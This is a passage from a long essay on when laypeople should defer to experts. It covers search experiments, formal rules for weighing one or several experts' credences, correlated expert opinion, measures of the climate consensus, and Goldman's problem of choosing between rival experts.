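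### When the strong view is most plausible

Worsnip thinks Lackey's objections work better against deferring to a single expert than against deferring to a consensus. One doctor might well prescribe an absurd number of pills, but it is hard to imagine nearly all genuine experts agreeing on something absurd, and if they did, they might be right. A consensus also makes it less likely that an individual's dishonesty, illness or eccentricity explains the opinion.

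Following a lone expert can be dangerous. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished molecular biologist who published in leading journals, denied that HIV causes AIDS. Grundmann says that Duesberg's influence on Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa led to a failure to provide antiretroviral drugs, which caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. A layperson might have been unable to answer Duesberg's arguments, but she could have found out that his colleagues had considered and rejected them.

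The strong view is also plausible when a layperson isn't competent to assess the data. Worsnip's example is someone without technical training who tries to work out from climate data whether human activity is warming the planet. Even if he gets the right answer, he has gone about it the wrong way. Worsnip adds that leaving the data alone needn't be irrational, because people plausibly aren't required to draw conclusions from evidence they can't evaluate. The experts' opinion may be the only evidence the layperson can use responsibly.

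Moral questions are the hardest for the strong view. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any moral experts, and if there are, we can't check their record as we can check a forecaster's. But deferring about morality isn't always a mistake. Lackey herself describes someone who knows she is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighed the colleague's judgement against her own, her sexism might distort the weighing. The case for deferring is convincing here mainly because she has a specific reason to distrust herself. Someone who took all her moral opinions from another person would have no such reason, and she might be unable to explain to the people she affected why she treated them as she did.

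Huemer's advice to suspend judgement applies when the experts are divided. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so an expert chosen at random is no more reliable than a coin toss. A layperson would need a special reason to think she could do better. The dispute over immigration and support for the welfare state seems to be such a case, since the 73 teams reached conflicting conclusions from the same data. A layperson who read a few of their analyses and picked the most convincing would have little reason to trust her choice.

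However, experts who disagree about one claim often agree about others. A layperson can still accept, on the immigration researchers' authority, that the answer from these data depends heavily on how one analyses them. Disagreement also comes in degrees. If 80% of experts accept a claim, it is usually a mistake to treat it as no more likely than its opposite. People who suspend judgement may also still have to act. A voter who has no idea whether immigration weakens support for welfare still has to choose a party, and can reasonably decide on other grounds. Finally, many public controversies involve values as well as facts. Huemer's own example is gun control. Experts may disagree about whether it is desirable because they value liberty and safety differently, and that is no reason for a citizen to have no view.

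### Do people who do their own research do better?

Huemer and Grundmann rely on claims about how well laypeople reason, and experiments can test some of these. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues tested the common advice to search online before believing a news story. In their first experiment, about 3,000 Americans rated popular articles published within the previous two days, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search for more information first. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were false or misleading. People encouraged to search were 19% more likely, in relative terms, to rate a false or misleading article as true, though the rise in percentage points was much smaller.

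In a second experiment, people rated an article, searched online and then rated it again. About 18% of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading changed their answer to true, while only about 6% of those who had wrongly called it true corrected themselves. The effects were similar for articles several months old and for articles about Covid-19.

A fifth experiment, which used a browser extension to record participants' searches and the results, helped to explain why. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality sources. Of the searches that used a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable source among the top results, compared with 21% of other searches. If a story is new or obscure, the only people who have written about it may be those who believe it. Aslett and colleagues call this lack of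 reliable coverage a "data void".

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories from low-quality sources, so the effect wasn't entirely harmful. The experiments provide better evidence about recent or obscure news than about old scientific questions. A parent who searches for "vaccines and autism" will find plenty of reliable material, but she may find little if she searches for an unusual phrase from an anti-vaccine article.

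Other researchers have found that searching can help. In *Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments and reduces partisan bias* (2023), Paul Resnick and colleagues asked liberal and conservative online workers to judge 374 articles. Some only read each article, while others also had to search for evidence and supply a link to the best they found. The searchers disagreed less along party lines, and their judgements came closer to those of journalists. The results may differ from Aslett's because having to identify the best evidence made people search more carefully.

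In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (2025), Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky reported on a later set of 21 experiments with nearly 10,000 people. They found that people tend to use search terms that reflect what they already believe. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy, for example, might search for its risks and find little that would change her mind. The same thing happened when people used ChatGPT. Prompting people to allow for this tendency had limited success, but giving them broader results led them to revise their beliefs more.

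Teaching may also help, if it covers the right skill. Sam Wineburg and colleagues gave high school students six lessons in "lateral reading", a method they took from professional fact-checkers. A lateral reader leaves an unfamiliar website to find out what others say about the people behind it, instead of studying the site closely. *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (2022) reports that 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than 228 who took ordinary classes.

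None of these experiments directly compared preemption with the total evidence view, since nobody told the participants what the relevant experts thought and then measured how they used their own reasons. But the experiments support Huemer's warning that a sincere attempt to investigate a claim can leave someone worse informed. They also fit Grundmann's distinction quite well, because the students improved by learning to investigate sources, which doesn't require expertise in the subject.

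### The cost to everyone else

Even if deference is good for each individual, it could be bad for a society in which everyone practised it. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society needs people who challenge accepted opinions. The challenger may be right, as many consensus views have turned out to be false. Even if the challenger is wrong, people who never hear objections to a true belief forget the reasons for it, and it becomes what Mill called a "dead dogma".

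Worsnip describes two further drawbacks of deference. First, large groups are good at reaching the truth only if their members judge somewhat independently, so if everyone copies the same few people, a large majority is hardly more informative than those few. Second, people who always defer don't develop their own ability to reason, so they need to defer even more. Grundmann accepts a version of the second point, arguing that if no layperson ever practised reasoning, there would eventually be no new experts to defer to.

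Even if widespread deference to experts would harm public debate, it doesn't follow that any particular person should believe something other than what the experts say. The health of public debate in fifty years isn't evidence about whether vaccines cause autism. Some philosophers, known as epistemic consequentialists, do think that what we should believe depends on how far believing it promotes true beliefs overall. Their critics offer cases like an atheist scientist who can get a research grant from a religious foundation only by coming to believe in God. The grant would lead to many discoveries, but this gives her no evidence that God exists. The critics seem right. Besides, as Worsnip notes, most of the harm occurs only if many people defer, and one parent's belief about vaccines will rarely change what many others do.

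The collective costs of deference do bear on what people should investigate, say and teach. Grundmann supposes that one of two leading moral philosophers, Philippa Foot and Bernard Williams, was slightly more reliable than the other. If the less reliable one had deferred, a valuable debate would have ended. His main reply is that experts usually have evidence and arguments that their rivals haven't fully considered, so the conditions for preemption don't hold between them. But even a researcher who privately thinks the consensus is probably right can spend years trying to refute it, as long as she thinks that the attempt is worthwhile and that she should report what she finds.

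Laypeople can contribute evidence without deciding what it shows. A parent who tells a vaccine-safety agency that her baby became ill after an injection doesn't have to believe that the vaccine was responsible. In 1999, after 15 such reports of bowel obstruction in infants, US officials recommended suspending use of a new rotavirus vaccine. Researchers confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

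## How much one expert, two rival experts or a consensus should move you

A layperson who accepts that she should rely on specialists still has to decide how much, and that question is partly mathematical. If a doctor tells her that a treatment has a 70% chance of working, she could become exactly that confident, or a little less. If a second doctor says 40%, she could average the two figures. And if she hears that 97% of specialists accept a claim, she may wonder whether they reached that view independently or copied one another.

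### One expert

The simplest deference rule is

C(*p* | the expert's credence in *p* is *x*) = *x*

Here C is your credence, and the vertical bar means "given that". *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) gives the example of a weather app that unexpectedly reports a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. Under the rule, your credence should become 0.3 whatever it was before, so the rule is a numerical version of the preemption view.

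Adopting an expert's probabilities makes most sense if she is calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and so on for her other figures. Roussos accepts that real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but points out that we usually don't know in which direction they err, so we still do better by adopting their figures than by keeping our own. Sometimes, though, we do know the direction. More than a quarter of the outcomes that Tetlock's political experts called certain or nearly certain didn't happen, so someone who heard such a forecast should have been less than 75% confident in it.

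Some philosophers defend the rule by appealing to accuracy, which they often measure with the Brier score. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed this score in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't.

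Suppose it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster says 70%, and you respond to this forecast with a credence of *y*. Your expected score is

0.7 × (1 − *y*)² + 0.3 × *y*² = 0.21 + (*y* − 0.7)²

If you have only the forecast, your expected score can't be lower than 0.21, and it rises as you move away from 0.7 in either direction. If you stay at 0.4, for example, it is 0.30.

In the general argument, an authority is someone whose expected score you judge to be better than yours would be without her. Copying her credence gives you her expected score. According to the argument, you will do worse if you depart from it, because you could improve on her only by spotting her mistakes, and if you could reliably do that for some kind of claim, she wouldn't be your authority on it.

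The last step doesn't follow. Suppose a consultant says she is 95% sure of each diagnosis but is right only 80% of the time. If your credence would otherwise be 0.5, copying hers improves your expected score from 0.25 to about 0.18, but a credence of 0.8 would improve it to 0.16. You can do better than the consultant without knowing which of her diagnoses are wrong, as long as you know that more of them are wrong than her confidence implies. So before you copy an expert's credence, she has to be both more accurate than you and calibrated, or at least you must have no idea how to correct her.

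Defenders of the argument accept a different exception, for a layperson who has evidence that the expert hasn't considered. He should then adopt the credence the expert would have if she knew about it. But that is hard to work out without knowing the rest of her evidence. An amateur detective who finds a new clue may think it points to the butler, when someone who had read the whole police file would see that it points to the cook.

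People are also rarely certain that someone is an authority. A weighted version of the rule allows for this. If *q* is your credence that the other person is better placed than you to judge the claim, then

new credence = *q* × her credence + (1 − *q*) × your own

Suppose your credence is 0.2 and an expert's is 0.9. If you are 95% sure that she is the better judge, you should move to about 0.87, and if you are only 50% sure, to 0.55. Strictly speaking, this supports the total evidence view, since your own opinion always counts for something unless you are certain that she is the better judge. In practice, your opinion will make very little difference when you talk to a recognised specialist about her own subject.

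The *q* in this rule has to be your credence after you have heard what the expert thinks. Zagzebski's patient may start out 99% sure that her doctor knows best about medicines, but she is even surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. She should revise the belief she is less sure of, so *q* falls sharply and she keeps her opinion about the pills. A weakness of the rule is that it gives no weight to people who are generally no better than you at judging a claim, though they may know something about it that you don't.

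### Two experts who may disagree

Al and Bert are both good weather forecasters, and you would be happy to adopt either one's forecast if it were the only one you had. If you hear both and they differ, it seems natural to take an average, perhaps giving more weight to whoever has been more reliable. But Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proved that this plan is incoherent. No credences that obey the laws of probability can meet all four of these conditions:

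1. You aren't certain that Al and Bert will give the same forecast.
2. If you learn only Al's forecast, you adopt it.
3. If you learn only Bert's forecast, you adopt it.
4. If you learn both, you adopt a weighted average, with fixed positive weights that add up to 1.

The proof is short. Let A and B be the two forecasts, and let α and β be their weights. If Al says *a*, your credence in rain must be *a*, by the second condition. But it must also equal the average of the credences you might have after hearing Bert as well, weighted by how likely you think each of them is. By the fourth condition, that average is α*a* plus β times the forecast you expect from Bert. So

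*a* = α*a* + β × E(B | A = *a*)

where E stands for the expected value. Since α and β add up to 1, E(B | A = *a*) must be *a*. In other words, once you have heard Al, you must expect Bert to say the same on average. The same reasoning with the names swapped shows that E(A | B = *b*) must be *b*. The first of these results implies that E(AB) = E(A²), and the second that E(AB) = E(B²). Therefore

E[(A − B)²] = E(A²) − 2E(AB) + E(B²) = 0

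A square is never negative, so the expected squared difference can be zero only if you are certain that there is no difference. This contradicts the first condition.

Schwarz, in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, gives a less formal explanation. Suppose neither forecaster ever goes below 1%, and Al says 1%. Bert's forecast can't be lower, so if it might be higher, averaging the two could raise your estimate above 1% but never lower it. Your estimate should therefore already be slightly above 1% after hearing only Al, which means you aren't fully deferring to him.

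Gallow shows that letting the weights depend on the forecasts doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose a friend remembers that both forecasters gave a probability of 1/3, but not whether each was forecasting rain or dry weather. Each forecast for rain is therefore either 1/3 or 2/3. If you defer to each forecaster separately, and also adopt their shared figure whenever they agree, you again have to be certain that they agree, whatever the weights.

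He himself thinks we should stop deferring to each expert individually when we plan to use both. In one coherent set of credences for this example, you still split the difference when Al and Bert disagree, but if you hear only that Al said 1/3, you move to 5/12, which is reasonable because Bert may have said 2/3. Alternatively, you could rank the forecasters, always follow Al, and use Bert only as a clue to what Al thinks.

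Wroński and Gyenis (2024), in *How to serve two epistemic masters*, extended the theorem to every method that gives a result strictly between two differing opinions, provided each expert has finitely many possible opinions. One way around it is to trust an expert only approximately. In one of their examples, you can defer perfectly to Bert and stay within 2/15 of Al, although the two always disagree. In another, where the experts disagree only 4% of the time and never by much, you can defer perfectly to one and stay within 0.002 of the other. So when experts mostly agree, the theorem still allows something very close to full deference.

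Another option is to combine the two opinions with a method whose result can fall outside their range. This sometimes lets you defer fully to both experts, but Wroński and Gyenis also found cases where it stops you from deferring to an expert you could have trusted fully if you had averaged the opinions. They were troubled that whether you can fully trust one expert may depend on which opinions the other might hold, and they suspect that the usual deference rule doesn't properly capture perfect trust.

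### Why two opinions can be worth more than their average

*Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) uses an example with marbles to show why a combined opinion should sometimes fall outside the range of the opinions it combines. Carmen has an urn with 25 white and 25 black marbles, and she secretly marks one of them. She puts it in a jar with nine others drawn at random and shows the jar to an expert, Ivy. Ivy sees eight white marbles and two black ones, so her credence that the marked marble is white is 0.8. Carmen then replaces the nine unmarked marbles with a new random selection and shows the jar to Zack, who also sees eight white marbles and reports 0.8.

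If you know how Carmen ran the experiment, you should be more confident than either of them. Your odds were even at the start. Ivy's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, because it moves you from even odds to 4:1. So does Zack's, and he saw a separate sample, so together they take you to 16:1, or a credence of about 0.94. If Ivy's credence is *y* and Zack's is *z*, the formula for an even starting point is

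*yz* / (*yz* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *z*))

But if Zack never looked in the jar and only repeated what Ivy said, you should stay at 0.8. The two reports are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports, such as averaging them to get 0.8, can be right in both.

How much two experts should move you also depends on what people thought before the experts investigated. Suppose you and both experts started out 90% confident in a claim, and after finding independent evidence, each expert reports 80%. Each must have found evidence against the claim, since their odds fell from 9:1 to 4:1. Combining the two pieces of evidence should lower your confidence to 64%, which is below either expert's.

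Most real experts share some evidence and have some of their own. Weatherson tested this by having Carmen replace only some of the marbles between the two inspections. The more she replaced, the further the correct credence moved from 0.5, in nearly equal steps. He therefore suggests estimating how independent the experts' evidence is, from 0 to 1, and moving that fraction of the way from an average of their opinions (he uses a geometric average) to the result for independent evidence. For two experts who each have a credence of 0.8 and share about half their evidence, this gives 0.87. A layperson could make a rough estimate this way, though she would have to guess how much evidence the experts share.

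The WHO committee and the American Academy of Pediatrics have both rejected a link between vaccines and autism, relying on many of the same published studies. Their agreement makes it less likely that either misread those studies, but it is much weaker evidence than two separate sets of studies would be.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right. Suppose that each member of a group votes on a yes-or-no question, that each is right with the same probability, and that, whatever the correct answer is, their votes are independent. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If it is below one half, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

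| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

These figures are the chance, before anyone has voted, that a majority will be right. Once you know the result, you can use the margin of victory. If each voter is right 60% of the time, each vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and opposing votes cancel out. Starting from even odds, a 6–4 vote gives odds of 1.5² to 1, or 2.25:1. A 60–40 vote gives 1.5²⁰ to 1, or more than 3,000:1, although the percentage split is the same.

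Nobody should be that confident in a claim because 60 specialists accept it and 40 don't. The calculation wrongly assumes that the specialists reached their views independently. In the immigration project, for instance, the teams rejected the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies in 54 of their conclusions and supported it in 23. If these had been independent votes of this kind, the odds against the hypothesis would be nearly 300,000 to 1. But the teams all used the same data, so any flaw in it could have misled all of them, and the organisers treated the results as a sign of how uncertain the answer was.

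A related formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of a large group. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a quantity, such as next year's inflation, and you average their estimates. If their errors are equally large on average and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates.

| Correlation between errors | Value of 10 estimates | Value of 100 | Value of 1,000 |
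|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in any two experts, 100 estimates are worth about nine independent ones. Another 900 estimates would add the equivalent of less than one more, because the total can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 10.

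A few independent groups can still provide very strong evidence. If ten groups are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and all ten agree, the odds in favour of their answer rise by a factor of about a million. Finding out how many separate ways there are of reaching a conclusion is therefore usually more useful than counting the people who accept it.

### Does a follower's opinion count?

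Goldman used the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a layperson has already taken the guru's opinion into account, he argued, learning that a thousand followers agree should make no difference. Let X be the fact that the guru believes a claim H, and let Y be the fact that a follower does. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

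The first factor is the ratio for the guru alone. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1 divided by 1, and his agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if he follows the guru only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to do so when the guru is wrong. His agreement counts only if he is more likely to agree when the guru is right.

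A second person's belief can be at least partly independent of the first person's in two ways. She may have reached it separately, for instance by running her own experiment. Or she may have started from the first person's reasons and looked for objections to them, and so might have caught a mistake. Goldman thinks laypeople can often expect scientists to be partly independent in this sense, because scientists criticise one another's work.

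Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and offers a qualified defence of deciding by how many experts hold each view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain Coady's argument with the example of people who all believe a meteorologist's forecast. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists. If sensible people who know the meteorologist's record trust him, their agreement gives a stranger more reason to believe the forecast.

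This seems right, but it doesn't refute Goldman's formula. Suppose you think the meteorologist is equally likely to be good, and so right 90% of the time, or useless, and so right half the time. If rain and dry weather were equally likely to begin with, his forecast of rain should give you a credence of 0.7. Now suppose a local farmer follows 80% of good meteorologists and 20% of useless ones. When you learn that she follows this one, your credence that he is good rises to 0.8, and your credence in rain rises to 0.82. She favors good meteorologists, who are right more often, so from your point of view she is more likely to follow him if he is right than if he is wrong. This makes the second factor in Goldman's formula greater than 1.

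Your credence in rain can't rise above 0.9, however many such followers there are, because they can only convince you that the meteorologist is good. A second good meteorologist with her own instruments could raise it well above 0.9. Coady's followers therefore matter most when you don't know whom to trust and hardly matter once you know that the expert is good.

Lackey raised a different objection in 2013, which *Belief Dependence*, by Barnett, illustrates with students in a logic exam. Chad copies his answer from Beth. Lackey thinks his agreement provides some extra support if he first checked her answer, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. If he copied her without thinking, it provides none, because he was irrational and so isn't Beth's equal as a source. Lackey argues that either way, we don't need a special principle saying that dependent opinions don't count.

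Barnett replies with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people determine the sex of chickens by watching how the birds walk, and Dawn does it by watching how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say that a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, you should be undecided, because the millions all used one method and Dawn's equally reliable method gave the opposite answer. This holds even if the millions have never met or copied one another.

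He explains this with a test. A second opinion adds nothing to the first if, before hearing either, you could have been certain that the second person would reach the same conclusion as the first. Anyone who knows the method and hears one of the millions can predict what the rest will say. But if Chad might have found a mistake in Beth's answer, you couldn't have been sure he would agree, so his agreement gives you more evidence.

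However, an answer can be unpredictable without adding evidence. If Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer whenever he gets a six, you can't be sure what he will write, but you learn nothing new about logic from his answer. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn asks three reliable friends who work separately and adopts the most popular answer. She may well be the most reliable of the four, but she adds nothing for anyone who has already heard the other three. Similarly, a medical association that endorsed whatever most published studies concluded would be an excellent source for a parent who hadn't read them, but she shouldn't count its endorsement as another study.

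### When a consensus indicates knowledge

A layperson usually can't calculate how much thousands of specialists depend on one another. The philosopher Boaz Miller offered a more practical test in *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013). Researchers may agree because they know something, but they may also agree because they share a bias or have a common enemy. Miller argued that we should take a consensus to reflect knowledge when that is the best explanation of it, and gave three conditions for this:

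- Social calibration: the researchers mean the same things by their terms and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, so that their agreement is real and not merely verbal.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- Social diversity: the people who agree come from different backgrounds and have different interests, so a bias that affects one group is less likely to explain why they all agree.

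The last two conditions check for independence, in the evidence and in the people. The first condition works slightly against this, since people who share assumptions can share mistakes, but without it they may not be agreeing about the same thing. Miller's test isn't infallible, because researchers with different methods and politics can all be wrong, but a layperson can apply it more easily than a correlation formula.

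Climate scientists' agreement that humans are warming the planet does well on the test. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors common definitions, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. The evidence is also varied. The chemical make-up of the carbon dioxide in the air shows that much of the added gas came from fossil fuels. Satellites have recorded less heat escaping to space at the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun.

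The most persuasive evidence that a consensus is socially diverse comes from people who had reasons to reach a different conclusion. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found that the oil company's own scientists reported projections from 1977 to 2003 of which 63% to 83% were accurate. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted earlier temperature studies, set up a new one called Berkeley Earth, partly with money from a foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch. In 2012 he announced that global warming was real and that humans had caused almost all of it.

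The consensus does less well in other respects. American scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats, and most climate research comes from wealthy countries. Climate models aren't fully independent either, because research groups share code and ideas. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated that 24 leading models were worth only about eight independent ones, so agreement among models is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all independent. But the satellite and chemical measurements and Muller's temperature record don't depend on those models.

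### Measuring the climate consensus

The famous 97% figure comes from *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013), by John Cook and colleagues. Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". They judged that 32.6% of the abstracts endorsed the view that humans were causing global warming, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% expressed uncertainty and 66.4% took no position. Of the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed the view.

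Critics objected that it was misleading to say 97% of papers agreed when two-thirds of the abstracts took no position, and that the volunteers came from Skeptical Science, a website that argues against climate scepticism. Cook and colleagues had partly addressed both problems by asking researchers to rate their own papers. These researchers rated 2,142 papers and judged that only 35.5% took no position. Of the rest, 97.2% endorsed the consensus. The volunteers' views are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although researchers who agreed with the consensus may have been more willing to reply.

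In *Climate Consensus and "Misinformation"* (2015), David Legates and colleagues raised a stronger objection, that only 41 of the abstracts (0.3%) explicitly said humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. Many of the others only said or implied that humans had contributed to it. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the 97% figure as if it measured agreement about how much warming humans have caused, let alone how dangerous it is. But 0.3% is a poor estimate of how many scientists agree, because it counts every paper that doesn't mention the question as a failure to endorse the claim, and someone writing about coral reefs or solar panels has little reason to restate it.

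The economist Richard Tol criticised the study's sampling and the consistency of its ratings in a 2014 reanalysis, but said he had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported the view that humans are causing climate change.

Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry updated the count in *Greater Than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (2021). They found four sceptical papers in a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012. When they searched the whole collection for words that sceptical authors tend to use, they found 28. Their headline figure counts papers that take no position as part of the consensus, which is questionable, since the people who wrote them may agree, doubt or be indifferent. But leaving those papers out still gives a figure of more than 99%, because several hundred papers in the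 sample endorsed the consensus and only four were sceptical.

A survey of scientists can partly answer someone who suspects that journals reject sceptical work or that scientists keep their doubts to themselves, which a count of papers can't do. *Consensus Revisited* (2021), by Krista Myers and colleagues, reports that 91% of 2,780 Earth scientists said human activity was the main cause of recent warming. Agreement rose with expertise and reached 100% among the climate scientists who had published the most. A sceptic might reply that people who disagree don't get to publish much, and no survey of established researchers can rule this out. The evidence from Exxon is more useful here, because the company's scientists didn't need a climate journal's approval to keep their jobs.

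Specialists depend so much on one another that whether 97% or 99% of them agree should barely change a layperson's confidence in a claim. It would also be a mistake to use either figure as the probability that the claim is true. If all the specialists had relied on one bad instrument, 99% of them could agree and be wrong, whereas agreement among 80% could be strong evidence if they had used ten good instruments of different kinds.

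### What happens when people hear about it

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree, so campaigners often publicise the level of agreement. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested this approach on 10,527 people in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2024). Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Others also read that 88% agree that it is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

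The 97% message made people's estimates of the consensus considerably more accurate (Cohen's *d* = 0.47, in standard deviations), so the average person who read it did better than about 68% of the control group. It changed their own beliefs about climate change much less (*d* = 0.06 to 0.10). Its effect on worry was *d* = 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.10), and it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the 88% figure made no further difference.

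Earlier experiments had similar results. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccination. A single message about the scientific consensus shifted people's perceptions of what scientists believe by 0.55 standard deviations, but shifted their own beliefs by only 0.12.

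The gap doesn't prove that people respond irrationally to experts. Many participants already accepted that humans were changing the climate, so their beliefs couldn't shift much further. Others may have thought that the scientists depended too much on one another, which a percentage alone couldn't disprove. Support for a policy can also reasonably change less than beliefs about the climate, because it depends on what the policy costs and who would pay for it.

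Većkalov and colleagues used online convenience samples, so the averages may not hold for each country's population. Still, the messages had larger effects on people who trusted climate scientists less and on people with right-leaning politics, partly because these groups had underestimated the consensus more. This is evidence against the common worry that telling sceptical people about a consensus will only harden their views.

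## How a layperson can tell which specialist to trust

Counting the specialists on each side helps only people who already know who the specialists are. British parents faced this problem in February 1998, when Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at a London teaching hospital, published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, about twelve children with bowel symptoms and developmental problems. At a press conference he recommended separate injections instead of the combined MMR vaccine until researchers knew more about a possible link with autism. Other doctors said MMR was safe. Doctors on both sides had medical degrees, hospital posts and publications.

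Goldman calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a layperson has to decide which to believe without first becoming an expert. Scientists can judge a colleague partly by comparing her claims with what they already know about the subject, but a layperson has no opinions on it that he trusts. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see it, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good his eyesight is. Goldman suggests five sources of similar evidence about experts:

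- the arguments they give for their own views and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- other experts' appraisals of them, including degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

### Arguments, allies and credentials

The direct way for a layperson to be persuaded by an expert's argument is to check its premises and see that they support the conclusion. But most of the premises are usually what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell whether they are true. For example, a parent could read Wakefield's paper without being able to judge his account of the children's bowel tissue.

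A layperson can judge two experts indirectly by watching how they argue. If one keeps answering the other's objections, and the other never answers hers, the first probably knows the subject better. Quick, fluent answers may also suggest that an expert has met the objections before, though Goldman admits that skilled debaters can imitate this. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert debates well too. A failure to respond is harder to disguise, because even an audience without technical knowledge can notice when someone keeps repeating a claim after critics have answered it and never mentions their answer.

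Agreement among experts counts for more when they are independent of one another, and a list of supporters can also mislead readers about who the supporters are. In 1998 American opponents of a climate treaty began collecting signatures for a petition that disputed the danger of greenhouse gases. They eventually gathered more than 31,000, but a signatory needed only a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical subject. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote the covering letter, and the organisers enclosed an article laid out like one from the academy's journal. The academy publicly denied any connection with the petition.

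Credentials are the easiest of the five to look up. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because a university awards a doctorate to people who have mastered the methods and facts that its experts consider basic. *Misplaced trust in expertise* describes a case where checking credentials is enough to rule someone out as an expert. Del Bigtree produced a film promoting Wakefield's claims and runs an anti-vaccination group. Many people regard him as an authority on vaccines, but he has no medical training and comes from television, where he worked on a medical talk show.

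The same paper describes "rogue" experts, who are competent in a field but systematically give unreliable advice about it. Credentials don't distinguish them from reliable experts. Among the people the paper lists as promoting false claims about Covid-19 vaccines are Luc Montagnier, who shared a Nobel Prize in medicine, and Robert Malone, who did pioneering research on the mRNA technology behind some of those vaccines. Someone who believed them was trying to follow the experts. This helps explain how false beliefs about vaccines can spread even though most Americans still trust scientists. In surveys the paper cites, the share of US adults with confidence in scientists to act in the public interest was 76% in early 2016 and 77% in 2021.

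### Experts with reasons to mislead

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to believe the other. Interests can also distort an honest expert's judgement. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that difference may be because companies choose to sponsor analyses of their more promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify some suspicion.

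Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that much of the advice people depend on is unlike the example philosophers often use when writing about testimony, a stranger giving directions who has no special knowledge and no reason to lie. A mechanic, a lawyer or a politician knows far more than the person he is advising, both of them know this, and he may want something from her. Guerrero calls these situations "strategic expertise contexts". In them, the listener has to take seriously the possibility that the expert is lying, though Guerrero doesn't assume that he is. The mechanic's expertise helps her because he probably knows what is wrong with the car, but it also makes her less able to notice if what he tells her is implausible.

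Experts with a known interest in the answer can still provide useful evidence. Suppose a mechanic recommends new brakes to 95% of the customers who need them and 50% of those who don't. He is only 1.9 times as likely to recommend new brakes when a customer needs them as when they don't. But he is 10 times as likely to say the brakes are fine when they are (50%) as when they aren't (5%). People should therefore pay particular attention when experts say something that costs them money or embarrasses their own side.

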